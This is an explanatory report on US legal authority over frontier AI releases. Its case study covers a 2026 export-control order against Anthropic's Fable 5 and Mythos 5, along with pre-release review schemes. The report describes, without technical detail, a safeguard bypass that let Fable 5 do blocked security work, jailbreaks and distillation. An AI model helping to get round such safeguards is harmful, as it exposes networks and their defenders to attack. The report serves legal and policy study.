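# Legal power over powerful AI models: who can intervene, how releases are decided, and whose law reaches across borders

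## The three legal questions and the terms they use

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A company trains it on a large computing cluster, tests it, often uses it in-house for a while, and then sells access over the internet or publishes the model for others to run. A government may want the company to stop, wait or change something at any of these points.

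Whether a government can lawfully intervene in a powerful AI model depends on three questions. Does any law give its officials the power to act? At what point in the model's life does that power apply, and in what form? Does it apply to a company, a data centre or a user in another country? Courts and legislatures worked out many of the answers when dealing with steel mills, tariffs, medicines and reactors, and those older cases are the easiest place to start.

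### Where an official's power comes from

An official needs legal authority to give a private company an order. In the United States, that authority comes from either the Constitution or an act of Congress. This rule causes the most confusion with executive orders, the written directives a president uses to direct the executive branch, because they look like laws. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress, that such an order has legal effect only if it rests on one of the president's constitutional powers or on a power Congress has delegated to the president.

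In the standard case on presidential power, from 1952, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not halt production during the Korean War. The companies sued and won. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a remedy for labour disputes five years earlier. Later courts adopted the test in Justice Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act and weakest when the act goes against the will of Congress. When Congress has neither authorised nor opposed the act, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". A president who ordered a developer to withhold a model without a statute authorising it would be in that zone at best.

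Officials therefore look for an older statute with words broad enough to cover the new thing, and courts decide whether the words fit. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the government had based worldwide tariffs on a 1977 emergency law that lets a president "regulate" imports, among other things, after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. Six justices held that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. Three of the six also wanted "clear congressional authorization" for so large a power, but the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so the stricter test had no majority. The ruling left intact the law's express powers to "prevent or prohibit" imports and exports. An old trade or emergency law may therefore still cover an AI model, if the government's particular act fits the law's wording.

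### What happens when a company refuses

Governments use at least five kinds of instrument on AI developers, and these can look alike. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to a company that refuses.

A company that refuses to follow a statute breaks the law and faces a fine, a court order or sometimes prosecution, depending on the statute. To avoid these consequences, it has to persuade a court that the statute is unconstitutional or does not apply to the company.

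An executive order by itself instructs officials but does not bind private companies. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, an AI order standing alone creates no new statutory duty and displaces no state law. An order can bind companies when it uses a power that Congress has already granted. For example, the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence-related contracts first, and President Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. By contrast, the AI order he signed in June 2026 cites no statute and disclaims any mandatory licensing, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), which adds that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing statute or a new one. The next president can also generally revoke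 an executive order.

An agency order is a command to a particular company from a body that a statute has empowered to issue it. A company that refuses to obey normally breaks that statute. US export controls, which the Commerce Department administers, carry civil and criminal penalties. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, reports that in June 2026 officials first asked Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to hold back a release, without success. They then issued an export-control order, and Anthropic complied. A company can challenge an agency order in court, but it usually has to obey until a judge suspends the order. Challengers to a president's policy also tend to sue the officials who carry it out because, as Richards notes, the general statute on agency conduct does not let courts review the president's own acts directly.

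Contracts work differently because they make the government a customer. A company that refuses the terms loses the sale, and one that breaks terms it has signed may owe damages. But a large customer can also apply pressure in other ways. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), after Anthropic tried to limit how the US government used its models, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk and proposed purchasing terms that would give it free rein over any AI tool it buys. Anthropic and the government were still in litigation over the designation in the summer of 2026.

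Declining a voluntary commitment has no legal consequence. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its text at length, and that text leaves room for Congress or regulators to turn the steps into law later. The US government's early access to unreleased models also began as voluntary. EY describes agreements, announced on 5 May 2026, under which several developers volunteered this access to the Commerce Department's testing centre, then named CAISI.

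Voluntary arrangements can still change what companies do. Just Security argues that leading firms have an incentive to join because those that help design a review process also help decide who gets early access to the best models. Firms may also suspect that they will be ordered to comply if they refuse. But neither incentive gives officials legal authority, and a company that changes its mind can leave. The term "intervention power" is best reserved for legal authority to order a developer to withhold, restrict, change or withdraw a model.

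### Forms of control and the stages at which they apply

If no law governs releases, the developer alone decides whether and when to release a model. A government can intervene in several ways, which differ in how much control over that decision they leave to the developer.

- Notification: the developer must tell the government what it plans. The government learns something and can refuse nothing.
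- Evaluation: the government or an outside body tests the model or reads the developer's own assessment. If it finds a problem it can warn, and the developer still decides.
- Licence: the developer may not go ahead until an authority agrees.
- Recall: an authority can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model that is already out.

Evaluation and licensing are easy to confuse because both involve a government body examining a model before the public can use it, which is commonly called pre-release review. If the government doesn't respond, the release can go ahead under an evaluation scheme but must wait under a licensing scheme. A filing requirement can work like either one, depending on whether the authority may reject a filing.

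Having a power is also different from using it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a scoring exercise, assesses the two separately. One criterion is whether approval, licensing or filing rules apply to high-risk or frontier systems, and another is whether an authority has begun a suspension, withdrawal or restriction since 2024.

Each form of control can apply at several stages: before training, during internal use (the developer's own use of a model it has not released), at a limited release to chosen customers, at general release, or afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines requirements for the earliest stage that would become stricter over time. Developers would first have to notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment. This could be a safety case, a structured argument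 that the run is acceptably safe, like those required for nuclear plants. Eventually developers might need approval before starting a run, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses full licensing, which would require approval for training, publication of the model's weights, and access through an API (the interface by which other software calls a model). It bases the scheme on US aviation, medicines and nuclear regulation. Drug regulation is attractive because the regulator follows the product through several stages and is less likely to be surprised after approval. In the United States, requiring a licence for software that produces text may conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. The paper argues that the procedure would include enough legal safeguards for an aggrieved developer,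 but no such scheme exists yet, and a court might disagree.

A regulator that intervenes later has better evidence about a model but may have less control over it. Before training, there is no model to test, so the regulator has only forecasts of what the model will be able to do. By the time of internal use, the evidence is far better, but the company may already be using the model in its work, and a law that applies only on release does not cover that use. A limited release restricts the model to a small number of known users. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave what was then its most powerful model only to a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and the US government. General release produces the most evidence, but some of that evidence is harm that has already happened. Whether a government can do much about the model at that point depends largely on where the weights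 are.

### Hosted access and open weights

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make a model run. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers, which compute the answers to users' requests, so users never hold the model. The provider can close an account, add a filter, replace the model or switch it off. It cannot always limit these measures to the intended users. When the US order of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

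An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the two facts that matter most for the law: nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can get round its built-in safeguards, either with crafted prompts (jailbreaking) or by training the model a little further on their own data (fine-tuning). Jailbreaking works on hosted models too, but there the provider can patch the weakness or cut the user off, neither of which it can do with a downloaded copy.

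After an open-weight model is published, an order to the developer can still stop the next version, and an order to a website can take down the file, but neither removes copies people have already downloaded. A licence requirement or a ban on release can therefore be fully effective only before publication. After that, regulation has to target someone else. Khawam holds that export controls can still help at the right chokepoints. The largest models need expensive hardware, so companies that rent out computing power are one plausible target.

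### Whose law applies, and who can enforce it

*Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) defines extraterritorial jurisdiction as a state's competence to make, apply and enforce rules for people, property or events beyond its territory. Different principles govern making a rule and enforcing it, and most of the difficulty in cross-border AI cases comes from this difference.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to apply one's law to a person or an act. International law allows it on several grounds. A state may regulate what happens on its territory. It may also regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. The Restatement (Fourth), an unofficial but influential summary of the law by American lawyers, sets out this ground, and H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces the text. A state may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are. The American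 Society of International Law (ASIL) adds the nationality of the victim and universal jurisdiction over conduct that all states condemn. Universal jurisdiction has no obvious bearing on the release of a model.

The protective principle covers acts abroad against a state's security or a small class of its other basic interests. The examples in H2O's *Protective Principle* include espionage, certain acts of terrorism and counterfeiting currency. An AI-assisted theft of military secrets would probably fit, but ordinary fraud against a citizen would not.

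Several states can have a valid ground at once. Even then, under the older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a state should not apply its law where doing so would be unreasonable. The relevant factors include how direct and foreseeable the effect on its territory is and how closely the state is connected with the person responsible. This test leaves a good deal to judgement, and two states may each find their own claim reasonable.

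Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel, whether by searching, seizing, arresting, collecting a fine or shutting a machine down. A state normally has this authority only within its own borders, unless another state consents.

Suppose a developer in country A offers a hosted model that runs on servers in country B, and a user in country C uses it to break into the computers of a hospital in country D.

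| Country | Why its law may apply | Whom it can compel at home |
|---|---|---|
| A (developer) | Territory; nationality of the company | The developer, which can change the model or switch it off |
| B (servers) | Territory | The operator of the data centre |
| C (user) | Territory; nationality, if the user is a citizen | The user, and local internet providers |
| D (victim) | Effects; nationality of the victim | Nobody involved, unless the developer or the user has staff, assets or business there |

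Country D suffered the harm and has good grounds to apply its law, but it has the least power to enforce it. It can ask C to extradite the user or A to act against the developer, but either may decline. If the developer sells in D, however, D can threaten its business there. A large market such as the European Union can hope to use this threat to make foreign developers follow its rules, and the EU's AI Act covers foreign providers that place models on its market.

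If the developer had published the weights instead, the user could run a copy on a machine in C. Country B would no longer be involved, and an order from A to the developer would not stop the misuse.

### Five questions for each case

The cases involve different countries and very different instruments. Five questions make them comparable.

- **Who may act?** The answer should name a person or body and the legal source of its power, or else say that it has only persuasion.
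- **On what trigger and evidence?** A law may require a computing threshold, a test result, an incident or an official's belief that a risk exists.
- **How fast?** A power that takes months to use is little help against a model that people can copy in an afternoon.
- **Subject to what review?** This covers who can overturn the decision, and whether the company must comply while it waits.
- **How far abroad?** Both halves of jurisdiction count: whom the rule covers, and whom the state can actually compel.

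The tariff case shows how the answers fit together. The president acted alone under the 1977 emergency law. The trigger was his own declaration of an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat originating mainly abroad. In 2025 he raised one rate on Chinese goods from 34% to 84%, and to 125% the next day, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not settle the matter until 20 February 2026. The tariffs covered goods from all trading partners, but the government collected them from importers at home, so it never had to enforce them abroad.

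## The US export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, and the company responded by switching both off for everyone. The department issued the order under the law that controls exports of sensitive goods and technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls it the first enforcement of that law against access to an AI model.

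### From launch to restored access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company who said that before the release Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the US government and received its approval to deploy it.

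At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints this passage from Bloomberg. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The Atlantic Council attributes that figure only to reports, and Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it shut off both models that evening and left its other models running. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models,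 lost access in the middle of an evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the passage that lifted the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable although it had the stronger safeguards, probably because it was going to the general public, while Mythos 5 was going to a short list of known organisations.

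Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Spencer Fane counts the shutdown as 18 days, from the letter to its withdrawal, while the Atlantic Council counts 19, from the letter to the return of public access to Fable 5.

### Two accounts of the safeguard bypass

In his first letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no facts to support it. The trigger is mostly undisputed. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to make Fable 5 do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. The two sides disagree about how serious this was.

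Most of the government's account comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading with the company to cooperate. Sacks also presented the measure as temporary. InfoQ (2026) quotes him as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would return to general release.

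Anthropic published its first reply, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the same evening. It complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The bypass had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, the company wrote, all of them already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. By 30 June Anthropic had a longer account, which added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But every model Anthropic then tried could write the same demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, this bypass gave Chinese military intelligence nothing it could not already get from a Chinese model.

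Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had an obvious interest in the result. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter on 14 June. Their support is some evidence in its favor, but they had no access to whatever officials had seen. The government has not published evidence for the more serious interpretation.

The severity of the first finding was only part of the reason for the government's worry. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's public users from the hacking ability of Mythos 5, so an official who learned that one safeguard had failed could reasonably wonder what else would get through. Anthropic answered that it had built several layers of defence, and that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. It also argued that no developer can yet make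 a model immune to narrower bypasses. On that view, a government that recalled models over such bypasses would have to recall all of them.

### The legal basis, step by step

Lutnick cited one section of a statute and one section of a regulation. The letter he used and the deemed-export rule supplied the rest.

Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about a neighbouring provision, section 4817(b)(2)(B). Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), interprets the provision as requiring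 consultation among agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology for control. They asked whether Commerce had taken these steps and, if not, what authority it had to skip them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of Commerce that administers export controls. Under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, it can require a licence for a specific export if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or end user. The regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the finding of risk some factual basis, but finds no precedent for extending it to every foreign person regardless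 of country or use.

BIS normally changes export rules in public, but an "is informed" letter lets it privately impose a licence requirement on one company at once, without asking for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Those letters concerned dealings with specific counterparties and often came before a public rule. The Anthropic letter covered dealings with nearly everyone outside the United States and many people inside it.

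Under the **deemed-export rule**, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Releasing it to a German engineer on a work visa in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to Germany. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents, so the rule did not apply to green-card holders at Anthropic.

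Even with all four steps in place, Commerce needed a controlled item and a transfer of that item, and its claims to have both were new. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and has not enforced it. Instead of sending a letter, Commerce could have published a new control in a holding category that the regulations keep for items not yet on the main list. This would have taken longer, but every developer would then have known which capabilities concerned the government.

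The regulations exempt widely disseminated software, which gave Anthropic one possible way to avoid the order. The Harvard essay calls this plausible. The exemption seems harder to claim for a hosted model, because the public receives the model's answers but not the software.

### What Anthropic was supposed to be exporting

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the order might control: the weights, the model's dangerous outputs, or any access to the running model.

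Export law fits the weights best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the files. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The outputs theory relies on the definition of "technology", which covers information necessary to develop, produce or use another controlled item. A detailed answer about building a controlled cyber tool might qualify, but a translated email would not. Under this theory, the transfer is not in question, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the theory covers only particular answers, and Lutnick restricted whole models without naming the controlled items those answers might help someone build. To justify banning all use because some answers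 are dangerous, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, which was the fact in dispute.

Only the access theory supports the order as Lutnick wrote it, and BIS's past statements weigh against that theory. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has yet revealed the technology to anyone. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, the architecture or the code.

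The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If enough questions can extract much of what a model can do, the line between using it and acquiring it looks less firm. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. This is a good response for foreign users inside the United States, but a weaker one for users abroad, because the exclusion concerns only releases on American soil.

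The three theories give different results for different people.

| Person | Weights | Outputs | Access to the running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee in the US who can open the weights | Covered, as a deemed export | Covered for answers that contain controlled information | Covered, though the weights theory already suffices |
| Foreign user abroad | Not covered | Covered for the same kind of answer | Covered only if remote use is an export, contrary to BIS's earlier opinions |
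| Foreign user in the US | Not covered | Covered for the same kind of answer | Covered only if a reply "releases" the model's technology |
| US citizen abroad | Not covered, unless the citizen takes a copy out of the country | Possibly covered, because the answer goes to a foreign destination | Covered on the letter's wording |

The order may also have covered US citizens abroad. Lutnick's wording applied to foreign persons and, separately, to "any destination worldwide", although Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals and most press accounts did the same. If access is an export, an American who logs in from Paris is receiving an export to France, and Anthropic would have needed to check every user's location as well as nationality.

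A court that reached the question would have to decide how broadly to read "export" and "release" in the statute, as the Supreme Court did with the wording at issue in the tariff case.

### Why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the letter, the House passed a bill that would give BIS power over remote access. Mondaq records a vote of 369 to 22. The sponsors had chips in mind, because Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American processors were renting time on them through data centres elsewhere, and BIS did not regard the rental as an export. Representative Mike Lawler, who introduced the bill, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

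The bill is some evidence, but limited, for the claim by critics of the Anthropic order that BIS lacked the power it used in June. Congress can pass a bill to confirm an existing power as well as to create a new one, and courts tend to give little weight to what a later Congress believed about an older statute. Some of the bill's supporters also put the point more cautiously than Lawler did. Representative Gabe Amo said that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, and *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Sen. McCormick's office, uses the same word.

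Whether the bill would have authorised the Anthropic order depends on the version. The House text, US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk. It would probably cover foreign users of Fable 5 abroad and in the United States, if the model counts as a controlled item. It would not cover an American using the model from Paris. One cosponsor told the House that the bill concerned people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the House text has no such limit.

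The Senate version, US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), is much narrower. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, only cloud infrastructure (rented computing power, not a finished service such as a chatbot), and only "foreign persons of concern", who are tied to a short list of adversary countries. A student in Canada using Fable 5 would fall outside it for more than one of these reasons. The authority would also lapse after ten years. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief, argues that the Senate definition of cloud infrastructure is too narrow even for chips.

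Neither version is law. The Senate referred the House bill to its Banking Committee, where it remained in early August 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*.

### Who assessed the risk

BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler faced questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing, which S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation" of the dangers of letting the model spread.

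Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis. Kessler replied that another part of Commerce handled assessments, and he named CAISI, the department's model-testing centre. He also confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter. The four House members had asked about a different procedure, in section 4817, and Kessler's reported answer does not settle whether it applied.

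His testimony does not settle what the order was based on. If CAISI assessed the risk, its findings from before 12 June should be the main evidence for the order, but Commerce has released none of them. The only public account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order. They may still have found the particular bypass alarming, or someone else in government may have made the decisive judgement.

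The Atlantic Council proposes separating the two jobs by law, so that CAISI would review models and BIS could restrict one only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. BIS has the power to restrict models but is not primarily an evaluator, so it would rely on CAISI, which has the expertise but no power to restrict anything. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that developers who test voluntarily with CAISI may share less if what they disclose can lead to an order.

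### What a court could review

A company that objects to a federal agency's order would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on agency conduct. A judge would then decide whether the agency had followed the law and given adequate reasons. Congress removed most of that review for export controls. Section 4821 of title 50 exempts functions under the 2018 Act from the APA's rules on rulemaking and judicial review. A judge therefore cannot strike down an "is informed" letter under the APA merely because its reasoning is inadequate.

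A challenger can still argue that the order violates the Constitution, or that officials acted outside the powers Congress gave them. Judges rarely accept the second argument. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the same 2018 Act by putting it on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the denial of an injunction because the company was unlikely to show that Commerce had overstepped a clear limit in the statute.

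That standard makes the Anthropic order harder to challenge in court than it might appear. A challenger would have to show that the statute clearly excludes remote use, not just that remote use is probably not an export, and the statute does not mention remote access. BIS's advisory opinions help the challenger less than they seem to, because they are the agency's own positions and not limits set by Congress. The lack of public notice might be a better argument if section 4817 is mandatory, as the four House members believe.

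Anthropic did not sue over the export order, but its customer Legion LegalTech did, on 23 June, in federal court in Washington. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, had built its platform on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), Legion claimed that the order went beyond what the 2018 Act and other laws allow. It also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs are "informational materials", which the 1977 emergency law protects from control. The Harvard essay notes that export-control law has no equivalent protection, so the second argument matters mainly if the government relies on the emergency law instead.

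Mayer Brown still described the suit as pending on 30 June, the day Lutnick withdrew the order. The withdrawal gave Legion most of what it wanted and gave the government a reason to call the case moot. Legion could answer that Lutnick had kept the right to reimpose the controls.

A lawsuit would have been slow to protect Anthropic, and Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply in the meantime. Anthropic could also apply for a licence through BIS's ordinary online portal, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In the end, Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

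### The conditions for lifting the order

According to Spencer Fane, the letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform the government of malicious activity. DW also reports conditions from the letter, based on a copy that Reuters saw. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

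In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. For future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic promised government testers early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside the testers, a significant allocation of computing power, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others began drafting a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides had no shared way to describe what Amazon had found.

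Lutnick ended the letter by saying that Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The possibility of a renewed licence requirement puts pressure on Anthropic to keep commitments that would otherwise be voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June had set up a purely optional system for sharing models before release, and Anthropic now takes part in a similar arrangement under that pressure. Kessler told Congress that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of other companies that stay outside the June system, and that companies are now aware of this.

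The Atlantic Council reports that the settlement kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved US organisations, and that Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners. When Anthropic released updated versions of both models on 1 September, it put Fable 5.1 on general sale but still limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

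### The supply-chain-risk designation

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries. Just Security dates the designation to February 2026, while the Atlantic Council dates it to March.

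The designation relies on the government's power as a purchaser. It can make a company lose government business and make other customers nervous, but it did not stop Anthropic from releasing a model or selling one to the public. The export order had far wider effects because it took Fable 5 away from users who had no dealings with the US government. Rozenshtein calls the designation "legally dubious" but the framework behind the export order at least "facially plausible".

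Because the first measure followed a quarrel, some observers suspected that the export order was part of the same dispute. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But the order followed a specific report from one of Anthropic's partners, Sacks said from the start that he wanted Fable 5 back on sale, and Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks. Government agencies also differed in how they treated the company. Commerce had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, and the National Security Agency kept using Mythos while the Pentagon's designation stood. The public evidence does not establish a retaliatory motive for the export order, but the secrecy of the process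 makes one hard to rule out.

Anthropic's lawsuits in Washington and California against the designation were still under way after Fable 5 returned in July, according to the Atlantic Council.

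## US government review before release and the delayed launch of GPT-5.6

In the spring of 2026, before it turned to export controls, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had shared the model with only a few dozen organisations because of its skill at hacking. No statute required the company to ask permission before adding a partner, so the objection put pressure on Anthropic but had no legal force. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 June that Anthropic had still added another 150 organisations.

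Officials had good reason to want an early look at such models. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people about 20 hours. Developers increasingly learn of such abilities weeks or months before the small businesses and local governments that will have to defend against them.

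The government already had one regular way to examine unreleased models. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had been testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Many other leading developers joined on 5 May 2026. Because the testing is voluntary, CAISI can warn a developer about what it finds but cannot stop a release.

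### What Executive Order 14409 set up

In late May, President Trump nearly signed an executive order on government access to frontier AI models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House had already invited technology executives when it abruptly postponed the signing. Lennett calls the version Trump signed on 2 June nearly identical to the draft, but Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the final order cut the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30.

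Most of the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government and private computer systems. Section 3 deals with frontier models, in four steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", on the basis of a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
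2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. The order does specify that the benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but had ordinary hacking skills would apparently fall outside the scheme.

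Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build the benchmark and the voluntary framework. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The order does not mention CAISI, although the centre had been testing unreleased models for two years.

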